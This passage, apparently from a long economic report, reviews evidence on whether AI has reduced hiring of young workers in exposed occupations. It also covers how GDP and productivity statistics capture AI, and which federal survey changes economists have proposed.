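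That figure came from a comparison within firms. If a software company that employs many young programmers loses customers and cuts jobs of every kind, the cuts could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors avoided this mistake by comparing the change in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs at the same company in the same month. In November 2025, with two more months of data, they put the decline at 16%.

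The revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), with data up to June 2026, has a simpler headline measure that needs no statistical model:

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| All workers aged 35 to 40 | +11% |
| All workers aged 22 to 25 | −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
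| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is now at 89% of its old level. Had it kept pace with employment in other jobs, it would be at 110%, so it is 19% lower than it would have been (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The 19% measures this shortfall, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months. The earlier headline figures of 13% and 16% used a different measure, so they cannot be compared with the 19%.

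Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement, which is compatible with a large gap for the young because people aged 22 to 25 hold only around 7% of the jobs in the sample. The two most exposed fifths contained about 57% of these young workers in November 2022. If those jobs had also grown by 10%, employment of the young would be higher by about 12% of its starting level (0.57 × 21%), a difference of less than 1% of all jobs.

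Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, while hiring rates in the two groups have diverged. However, a study of unemployment claims in California found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates, so layoffs may play some part.

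The decline also varies with how people use AI. The researchers used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly collaborate with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in delegation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, and the relationship weakened with age. More collaborative use had no clear relationship with employment among young workers and a slightly positive one among workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, since it is hard to see why higher interest rates would particularly affect jobs in which people delegate to a chatbot, but it relies on Claude's classification of its own conversations.

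In ADP's data, pay has changed much less than employment. Young people's starting salaries show no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, though the figures leave out bonuses and company shares. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a much larger effect on earnings. New graduates from the most exposed college majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. The two findings are consistent if young people who get an exposed job earn the usual salary, while others end up in lower-paying work. The paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

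### How far the payroll results can be trusted

The comparison within firms has become weaker since 2025. In an appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the original estimate for the most exposed fifth at a decline of about 11%, a little below the 13% in their headline at the time. They then applied the same method to the newer data, after improving how they match job titles to occupations:

| Occupations, workers aged 22 to 25 | August 2025 version | Same method, data to June 2026 | Same data, more firms included |
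|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −11% | −5%, not distinguishable from zero | −7% |
| Second most exposed fifth | −10% | −12% | −11% |

All six estimates are in the same direction. But if AI were the main cause, employment should have fallen most in the most exposed jobs, and in the newer data it did not. The exposure scores may be too crude to separate the top two groups, or part of the 19% gap may come from events at certain firms that were unrelated to AI.

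ADP's clients are also unrepresentative of American employers, since they include few firms with under ten workers and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations. The researchers checked ADP's records against the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. In the survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in ADP's records. Given the survey's sampling error, its gap could be zero.

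The two sources agree on professional services, information and finance, where exposed jobs for young workers did 21 points worse than other jobs in the survey and 23 points worse in ADP's records. They conflict on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did 25 points better in the survey but 7 points worse at ADP's clients. The Census Bureau also changed its population weights in 2024, and without any weights the overall gap in the survey would be 5 points instead of 2. The evidence for a large decline is therefore good for white-collar business but poor for the economy as a whole.

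The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which covered 25,000 firms at launch, updates the main comparisons every month and lets visitors look up particular jobs. Employment has fallen noticeably among the youngest software developers and customer service representatives. Age makes little difference for stock clerks, while among home health aides, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

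The dashboard also tracks whether the problem is spreading to older workers. In July 2026, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds was 2.1% lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and 1.8% higher in the least exposed, according to ADP Research. The differences remain small for all ages together, with employment falling 0.2% in highly exposed occupations in the year to June and growing 0.6% in the least exposed, according to ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson.

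The dashboard includes only firms with five years of ADP records. If young programmers increasingly work for new companies, it will show fewer of them at older companies but won't show their new jobs.

### Evidence against a large effect

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of actual Claude use instead of theoretical scores. They found no detectable effect of heavier AI use on employment after controlling for lasting differences between occupations and for changes that affected all occupations in a given year. Real wages, however, grew more slowly in the occupations with heavier use.

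The employment result does not contradict the payroll results, because a decline confined to workers who hold about 7% of jobs would be hard to detect in a study that pools all ages. The wage result is similar to one in the ADP data, where the real base pay of people who stayed at the same firm grew more slowly in exposed occupations. However, the employment result does count against any claim that AI has already reduced employment across whole occupations.

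Danish evidence counts more directly against a large effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect on either, and their estimates ruled out average effects much larger than 1%. Their study has an advantage over the American ones because it records who used chatbots and which employers encouraged it. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much, and following people who have jobs may miss those who were never hired.

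Statistics Canada also found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians fell both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs with little exposure. A weak economy would produce that pattern, though AI could still have added to the fall in exposed jobs.

French data more closely resemble the American payroll data. "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT was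 not released until 30 November 2022, so AI is unlikely to have caused the start of the decline.

Comparing employers instead of occupations can give a different answer. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) finds slower employment growth in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not the same pattern when employers are compared by whether they have adopted it. Faster growth among adopters is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because adopters were often growing faster already or may be taking customers from rivals.

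Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes exposure studies with positive, negative and neutral results, and attributes the variation to how the studies calculate exposure. Which workers they count probably matters at least as much. The negative results mostly concern the hiring of young people, while many of the neutral ones concern workers of all ages.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

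The largest recent figure comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. According to the report, most of this shortfall comes from workers never being hired rather than from layoffs.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reproduces the chart behind the estimate. The chart extends the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. Actual employment is about 31.9 million, and the report counts the difference as missing jobs.

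About 700,000 of these jobs existed in April 2023. White-collar employment has fallen by that much since then, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have had to add to reach the trend line.

The estimate is very sensitive to that trend line. Assuming annual growth only about two-thirds of a percentage point slower than the old trend over the roughly seven years since 2019 would eliminate the whole gap. White-collar employment growth might have slowed that much without AI, for example because the population is ageing or because companies had already moved their paperwork to computers. The size of the gap therefore does not show how much AI contributed to it. The researchers themselves suggest that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

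The report also found that in industries where AI is widespread, the share of job postings for entry-level workers was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. This evidence is more useful because it compares the two over the same period. But AI-heavy industries such as software and finance also differ from others in how much they over-hired.

RAISE US has a stake in the subject. It is a non-profit founded by Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who signed "We Must Act Now", and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that it has more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

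### Rival explanations

In their revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several alternative explanations by controlling for other characteristics of each occupation. If interest rates were the real cause, for instance, the link between AI exposure and the decline should disappear once the comparison accounts for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. The table gives the relative decline for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth.

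| What the comparison allows for | Relative decline |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18% |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17% |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | 15% |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9% |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | 8%, not distinguishable from zero |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so the timing is consistent with this explanation. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and controlling for this sensitivity changes the results very little. The test measures sensitivity from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect on programmers at companies that depended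 on cheap investment money. Even so, the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell.

**Over-hiring.** Among young workers, employment in occupations exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed occupations, rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the early-pandemic rise. If companies had only been correcting their over-hiring, the fall should have stopped around late 2022, when relative employment was back at its 2018–2019 level, but it continued for about another 17 points.

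Over-hiring could also have a slower effect. American employers have been hiring and firing few people, and a company whose experienced staff stay has little reason to recruit. Exposed occupations often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on hiring at that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

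A tax change gave American companies a strong reason to hire fewer programmers from 2022, when they could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. Under the old rule, a start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in programmers' salaries had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only a tenth of those salaries in the first year, leaving a taxable profit of $900,000 and a federal tax bill of $189,000. But the estimated decline for young workers barely changes when the researchers exclude computer occupations, and is only slightly smaller when they exclude technology firms. Congress also restored the full deduction for domestic development in July 2025, and the gap kept growing over the following year.

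Some companies may avoid hiring beginners because new staff are hard to train remotely. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data and found that the link with AI became stronger, while the link with remote work weakened. They attribute the difference to the data, and suggest that the definition of junior staff may also matter, because Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the role instead of age.

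Of the alternative explanations, the payroll study handles education least well. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the estimated decline, from 18% to 9%, and among occupations where most workers have degrees, those more and less exposed to AI have fared similarly. Graduates may have suffered for other reasons, including what they missed at school and university during the pandemic. But AI is probably best at the kind of formal knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between more and less exposed occupations also appears where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

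The 19% figure is also likely to overstate AI's contribution because it covers the whole period since November 2022. According to the dashboard's notes, the research team's February 2026 update found that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

The other studies do less to separate these causes. Edlich and Slok control for anything that affects all occupations equally in a given year, but their estimate would still include the effect of a rise in interest rates that hurt programmers more than nurses. The trend line used to estimate the missing jobs doesn't account for any of the rival explanations.

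AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the decline in hiring young people for exposed jobs, particularly since 2024, but the evidence does not yet show how much.

### Data that would settle the question

Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequently updated data on every job in the country, including each worker's age and occupation. Such data would show whether young people whom ADP's clients no longer hire are finding similar work at smaller or newer firms. If they are, the 19% gap reflects a change in which firms employ young people more than a fall in their overall employment.

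To separate AI from other causes, researchers would also need to know when each employer started using AI, and for what. They can't learn this from ADP's records, because the firms in them are anonymous. As the closest substitute, the team grouped states by how heavily their residents use Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, more than in any other group. But those states may also have more of the technology companies that over-hired.

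If researchers knew when each employer adopted AI, they could check whether its hiring changed at that time. If AI is reducing the hiring of young support staff, firms that introduced an AI customer service agent in early 2025 should have cut that hiring before similar firms that introduced one in 2026. Some firms may stop hiring months before they buy the software, because they expect to need fewer people. Researchers would therefore also need to know when firms began planning to use AI, which they could learn through surveys.

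The cleanest evidence would come from employers that introduce AI at random. A company with 60 call centres, for example, could give an AI agent to 30 of them, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Suppose each group hired 100 people under 26 a month before the change, and a year later the centres with the agent hired 70 a month and the others 90. General conditions would explain a drop of 10 in both groups, and AI would explain the further drop of 20 at the centres with the agent. A few dozen such trials in different occupations would show how much AI reduces hiring inside firms that use it.

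The remaining information would have to come from national records that follow the people who would otherwise have got those jobs. These people might find equally good work within a few months, as happens in an economy that adjusts well, or they might still be earning 13% less several years later.

A recovery in hiring would help show whether AI has reduced young people's employment, even without new data. If hiring picked up generally while AI use kept rising, and young people in occupations exposed to AI benefited as much as everyone else, AI would turn out to have been a minor cause of the earlier weakness in their hiring. If hiring recovered for everyone else but not for them, interest rates and over-hiring would no longer be credible explanations.

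## Whether productivity and GDP statistics would show a transformation

If companies are using AI in place of young recruits, labour productivity, or output per hour worked, should rise. In the US, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But national statistics can miss part of what AI does, and some of the growth they record comes from building data centres, which raises output whether or not anyone uses AI well.

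### What GDP counts and what it misses

GDP adds up final output: what households and governments consume, what companies invest in, and exports minus imports. It leaves out what companies use up in making other products, because the price of the final product already includes it. A bakery's flour enters GDP as part of the price of bread. To find real growth, statisticians remove price changes. If spending on bread rises 5% and the price index for bread rises 3%, they record about 2% more bread.

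Most people pay nothing for AI, so most personal use adds nothing to household consumption. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and 400 million weekly users in May 2025, so fewer than 4% were paying. GDP includes the fee a student pays a human tutor, but a student who uses a free chatbot pays no fee to include. Knightley (2026) cites bank data in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* suggesting that 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. That comes to roughly $1 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion.

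Companies mostly buy AI services as an input to what they sell. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for AI and handles the same cases for the same fees. The AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million, the law firm's falls by $1 million, and the total doesn't change. GDP grows only if the firm's clients get more or better legal work, and the gain then appears under legal services with no sign that AI caused it. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the steam engine. Tables of what industries bought from one another would have shown more engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the shift to factory production.

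Companies also build software for themselves. Nobody sells it, so statisticians value it at what it cost to make. If AI cuts the cost of a booking system from $1 million to $400,000, recorded real investment falls by 60% for the same system, unless the price index falls too. Statisticians may also value public services at cost, so a welfare office that uses AI to decide the same claims with fewer staff may appear to produce less.

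Finally, price indices can miss improvements in quality. If a $20 subscription buys a much better model than it did last year, AI has become cheaper, but an index that tracks only the subscription price won't show it. Statisticians adjust for quality most easily with products like cars, which change slowly and have features they can list. Better quality can even reduce measured output. If a chatbot correctly tells patients they don't need an appointment, the health service records fewer appointments.

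### How much a price index can matter

Imagine that final spending on AI doubles from $50 billion to $100 billion in a $30 trillion economy, while the price of a unit of AI service falls by 90%. AI's contribution to growth is approximately:

contribution = average share of spending × log growth in quantity

AI's share of spending is 0.17% before the change and 0.33% after it, an average of 0.25%. The other steps depend on whether the price index includes the 90% fall:

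| Step | Unchanged price index | Quality-adjusted index |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Price of a unit | No change | One tenth |
| Quantity (spending ÷ price) | 2 times as much | 20 times as much |
| Natural logarithm of that increase | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Multiplied by 0.25% | 0.17 percentage points | 0.75 percentage points |

The choice of index changes the growth rate by nearly 0.6 percentage points, a large difference for an economy that normally grows by about 2% a year.

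A 90% fall in the price of AI output is realistic. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI economy* that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000%. If spending rises 2.4-fold and output 21-fold, the price per unit falls by 89%.

Correcting the index would hardly affect GDP, however, if the buyers were businesses using AI as an input. The corrected index would show that AI companies had sold 20 times as much instead of twice as much, but also that their customers had used 20 times as much. To calculate GDP, statisticians add the first figure and subtract the second. The correction would therefore move productivity growth from the industries that use AI to the industry that makes it, without changing the total.

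Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Software Eating the World?* that software a company owns counts as investment, while similar software it rents through the cloud usually counts as an input. A company that switches to the cloud may therefore appear to invest less even though it uses more AI.

### What Coyle and Poquiz would change

Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to collect much more detail about how production changes:

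| What current statistics miss | Data they suggest |
|---|---|
| How much companies spend on AI, and on which services | Purchase records that separate AI from other software |
| Better services at the same price | Price indices that use customer ratings and performance tests |
| Prices tailored to each customer | Records of individual transactions |
| New tasks under an old job title | Survey questions on tasks and time, and linked records of employers and employees |
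| Faster or reorganised production | Time taken per unit of output, and audits of how work flows through a firm |
| New kinds of AI business | Business registers that identify them |
| The value of data | Prices from data exchanges, and valuation questions in business surveys |
| Energy used in other countries | Tables that trace trade between industries across borders |
| Work moving between homes and businesses | Time-use surveys and records from household devices |

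They would also judge public services by their results, such as patients' health, instead of by their costs.

Carol Corrado, an economist at Georgetown University and one of Bontadini's co-authors, agrees that statistics change too slowly. US productivity data still group software producers with newspaper and book publishers. But in *Review of “Making AI Count”*, Corrado (2025) expects total factor productivity to capture AI's cost savings, as it did with earlier technologies, even if it doesn't show how AI produced them. The 2025 international accounting rules introduced a separate category for AI software, but she doubts its value because companies now build AI into products such as Microsoft Office. She would put more effort into price indices that estimate what each feature of a product is worth, and into statistics on business functions such as marketing.

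Corrado is probably right that a very large change would show up in the existing accounts. Statisticians would need the extra detail to tell whether AI caused it and to notice smaller changes.

### The productivity J-curve

Even with perfect price indices, GDP statistics would leave out much of the work of adopting AI. Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year, and it assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI. Measured output falls to $9.5 million. The new procedures are valuable, but national accounts largely don't record the work of designing them as investment. When the five return to their normal jobs, the company produces $11 million a year. Measured productivity falls by 5% and then rises by nearly 16%, although the company is only 10% more productive than when it started, and part of that 10% is a return on the earlier work.

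Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2018. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen cite it as a reason weak national figures today would not rule out large gains later.

Measured gains may also be small because the actual gains are small. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that only about 13% of working-age American adults use generative AI every day. Soto and colleagues add that experiments usually measure single tasks. A programmer who writes code 10% faster won't make the firm 10% more productive if the code then waits a week for approval.

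Economists could use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing figure unless they limit how much growth it could conceal. It lowers measured growth only while unrecorded investment is increasing. For the statistics to miss one percentage point of growth a year for three years, that investment would have to rise over the period by a total of 3% of output, to a level about $900 billion a year higher. The executives surveyed by Barrero and colleagues expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, which would come to roughly $280 billion across the private sector. Unrecorded reorganisation would have to cost over three times as much. That is possible, but it would take up so much staff time that a survey of managers should detect it.

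### What the latest figures show

The 4.9% for the third quarter is an annualised rate, so output per hour rose about 1.2% in three months. The figure may change again. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the early November estimate of 3.6%, which BLS raised by 1.3 points a month later, mostly because new data had raised output. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) had raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. One month's revision to productivity was more than twice as large as the effect of the price index in the example.

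Longer periods are more informative. Productivity rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter and has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. This is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

Total factor productivity has improved much less. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, an analysis from the San Francisco Fed, compares three periods:

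| Average annual growth | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Total factor productivity | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Since 2023, 1.3 points of the 2.5% growth have come from companies investing in more equipment and software and using their existing capital more intensively. Only 0.7 points came from better technology and methods, barely more than before. Annual figures in Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* show total factor productivity's contribution to labour productivity growth falling from 1.5 points in 2024 to 0.8 points in 2025, while AI use was rising.

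### Separating data centres from the people who use them

Much of the investment is in AI. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But buying a $1 million server from Taiwan adds nothing to US GDP, because it adds $1 million to investment and $1 million to imports, which are subtracted.

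Estimates of AI's share of growth therefore depend heavily on how they treat imports. Knightley finds that technology investment, broadly defined, accounts for 50% of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counting only computers and software reduces this to 44%, and subtracting net imports reduces it to 36%. Soto and colleagues reach a similar share by a different method, estimating that AI-related spending added a net 0.73 points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Torsten Slok of Apollo gives a higher estimate of 1.3 points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

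About a third is the most defensible of these estimates, but it doesn't mean growth would have been a third lower without AI. The categories include ordinary office computers and software, and AI projects compete with other projects for builders, chips and money. Knightley notes that other business investment fell year over year for six straight quarters up to early 2026. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, reports that the official price of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter because of demand for chips. AI services can become cheaper at the same time, because better algorithms get more from each chip.

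There is much less evidence that users of AI have become more productive. In the Kansas City Fed bulletin *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the improvement since late 2022. Differences in AI adoption explained 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries, but only 3% of the variation in how much their contributions had changed since the 2010s. Many of the heavy users were apparently already growing quickly. Li similarly found that professional services now contribute more to national productivity growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, do not.

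Corrado reads the evidence more optimistically. She and her co-authors found that making and using software accounted for about half of the growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024, which she takes as a sign that AI has already had a very large effect. But this covers software of every kind, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of 2022, so the finding is little help in judging how much of the growth was due to AI.

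Productivity statistics may take several years to confirm a real acceleration. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a long period of fast growth. With data to the end of 2025, the probability is 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, when the internet boom was already under way, the results were also uncertain, and the probability based on labour productivity was again higher. Uncertain results don't show that an acceleration is under way, though, because a temporary rise would also produce them.

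### Possible additions to GDP

**What free AI is worth to consumers.** Researchers can offer people money to give up a service for a month and see who accepts. If 100 million Americans wanted an average of $20 a month to give up AI assistants, the assistants would be worth $24 billion a year to them, or 0.08% of GDP. Coyle and Poquiz also mention using the price of the paid version, but this probably overstates the value, because free users have chosen not to pay it. Either method would improve estimates of living standards, but neither would measure production or jobs.

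Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate account, "AI GDP", that brings together AI activity now scattered across many industries. They estimate that, adjusted for quality, it grew by more than 2,500% in each of 2024 and 2025. Such figures seem to explain why, as the newsletter Import AI put it in June 2026, people who work on AI find it impossible to square its capabilities with ordinary economic data. But AI is still a small industry. According to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?*, Americans spend about $250 billion a year on AI computing, which GDP already counts. That is about 0.8% of the economy. An index of AI prices would be useful mainly as an early indicator, because a steep fall gives businesses a reason to use more AI, but it can't show whether they get anything valuable from using it.

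The labour share, the fraction of output that goes to workers, was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.4% while hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation. Automation would lower the labour share, but so would anything else that raised profits, and the share had already fallen a long way before generative AI existed.

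Bontadini and colleagues suggest comparing the income of AI capital with the income of labour. In the simplest version of their model:

change in AI's income relative to labour's = (change in wages relative to the price of AI) ^ (σ − 1)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. If AI becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and σ is 1.5, AI's income relative to labour's rises about threefold. If σ is 0.5, it falls by two-thirds. With Korinek and McKelvey's figures for spending and prices, the equation gives a σ of about 1.4, which would mean that AI readily replaces labour. This reading is too simple, because AI developers are spending heavily in the hope of future sales, and Bontadini and colleagues warn that a few such firms dominate the data. The measure would be much more useful for companies that use AI but don't develop it.

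Surveys of established firms can miss new AI-based competitors. The business registers that Coyle and Poquiz propose would help find them. A count of new firms could mislead, because people who lose their jobs may register as freelancers. A rise in new firms would be better evidence of a transformation if they survived, sold more per worker than older rivals and took customers from those rivals.

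### The pattern that would indicate a transformation

A temporary boom would not meet the definition of transformative AI in Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's research agenda. Total factor productivity growth would have to rise from the current 0.7% to at least 3%, if its historical average is 1%, and stay there. Four economists whose paper Fortune (2025) summarised compare AI with the light bulb, which raised output per hour permanently but raised its growth rate only while people were still installing bulbs. If AI makes the economy 10% more productive over ten years and then stops improving it, annual growth will be about one percentage point higher for that decade and then return to normal.

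The gains would also have to appear among AI's users. Soto and colleagues sort industries by exposure to AI, with finance and professional services near the top and construction and hospitality near the bottom. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, but it did before generative AI too. A widening gap would suggest that AI was responsible, especially if the gap was widest where firms used AI most.

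A slowdown in data-centre construction would provide the clearest test of whether AI is raising productivity. In the first quarter of 2026, AI investment accounted for about 0.7 points of the 2.1% GDP growth. If that investment levelled off and growth stayed strong because banks, law firms and hospitals were producing more with the same staff and equipment, the gains would be coming from the use of AI. If GDP growth fell and total factor productivity growth stayed near 0.7%, the boom would have come mostly from construction.

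GDP growth might not show a transformation if AI replaced paid services with free ones. Suppose that over five years households stopped buying services worth 5% of GDP because AI provided them free. Measured growth would be about one percentage point a year lower until the money and workers moved elsewhere, even though people still had the services. To recognise this, statisticians would need data showing a collapse in spending on advice, tutoring or translation, and surveys showing that people were getting as much of them as before.

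## What economists ask of official statistics

The US government already runs surveys that could supply much of the missing evidence about AI and work. Economists mostly want the government to improve these surveys by questioning more people, asking about AI, and linking workers' answers to employers' answers.

### A larger household survey

The September 2025 letter to the Labor Secretary asked for a larger Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, with a higher response rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) *Report to the Appropriations Committees* (2026) describes how much precision the survey has lost. Its sample of 60,000 eligible households is the same size as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61%. Over the last 15 years the response rate has fallen from just over 90% to somewhat under 70%. Each respondent now represents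 about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. A monthly change of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate used to be statistically significant, but BLS now needs two months of data to be equally sure.

The loss matters most for small groups, where economists expect to see AI's effects first. Suppose 300,000 Americans aged 22 to 25 work in customer service. With one respondent for every 3,500 people, the survey would include about 86 of them. If AI eliminated 19% of their jobs, that number would fall to about 69, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Even under generous assumptions, the sample would have to more than double before a comparison of two months could reliably detect the job losses. Pooling several months of data would help, but it would delay the result.

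Doubling the household survey's sample would reduce sampling error by 29%, while raising the response rate from 67% to 90% would add nearly 14,000 households and reduce it by about 14%. But a low response rate can also bias the results if the people who refuse differ from those who answer. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that studies by agency staff found only limited bias of this kind in the survey.

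The Current Population Survey's sample hasn't grown since the letter. BLS and the Census Bureau, which conducts the interviews, have focused on letting people respond online. They tested this in 2025 on 8,000 new respondents and 8,000 who had recently finished their time in the survey. They planned a second test for 2026 and aim to phase in changes from 2027 through 2028, according to The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026).

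Online response could save money, but people may answer a question on a screen differently from the same question in an interview. If more of them said online that they had looked for work, measured unemployment would rise even if the economy had not changed. BLS therefore wants to run a second survey of 45,000 households beside the official one for about 18 months, and then add its sample to the CPS. It expects 40,000 of those households to be eligible, and if all of them stayed, sampling error would fall by more than a fifth. The agencies estimate that the whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. GAO reported in June that a lack of funding might delay the switch.

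### Asking workers and employers about AI

The September 2025 letter also proposed a CPS supplement, an extra set of questions, on AI and entry-level work and training. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, contains draft questions. Every month, interviewers would ask whether people had used generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. In a longer annual supplement, interviewers would ask how many extra hours people would need without AI, whether their team had grown or shrunk because of it, and why non-users did not use it.

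Survey respondents who report whether they use AI also report their jobs, hours and earnings, so researchers could compare AI users with non-users directly instead of guessing from their occupations. But to answer the question about extra hours, people have to imagine a week they didn't have, and someone who was never hired can't report that an employer's AI was the reason. BLS mentions AI in its modernisation report only as an opportunity for a larger redesign "in the coming years".

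Nine members of the U.S. Senate (2026) made a more ambitious request in a letter to the agencies in March. They asked BLS to add questions to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which counts vacancies, hires and departures each month but does not record the occupations involved. Employers would report the occupations and wages of people who joined or left, and how many hires, postings and layoffs were directly related to AI.

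Data on occupations would be very useful, because most of the evidence of harm from AI concerns hiring. The Foundation for American Innovation nevertheless opposes adding questions about occupations and AI to the survey. Only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month, too few for detailed results by occupation, and a much longer form might lead some of them to stop responding. To answer the questions about AI, managers would also have to guess how many people they would have hired without it.

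The senators also asked for AI questions in the National Longitudinal Survey, in which BLS follows the same people for decades. A new group of young Americans is due to start in 2027, and the foundation wants BLS to ask them how often they use AI for school or work and what their schools and employers allow. Their answers could show whether early use of AI leads to better careers, though not for years. If BLS leaves the questions out of the first round, it can't collect reliable answers about that period later.

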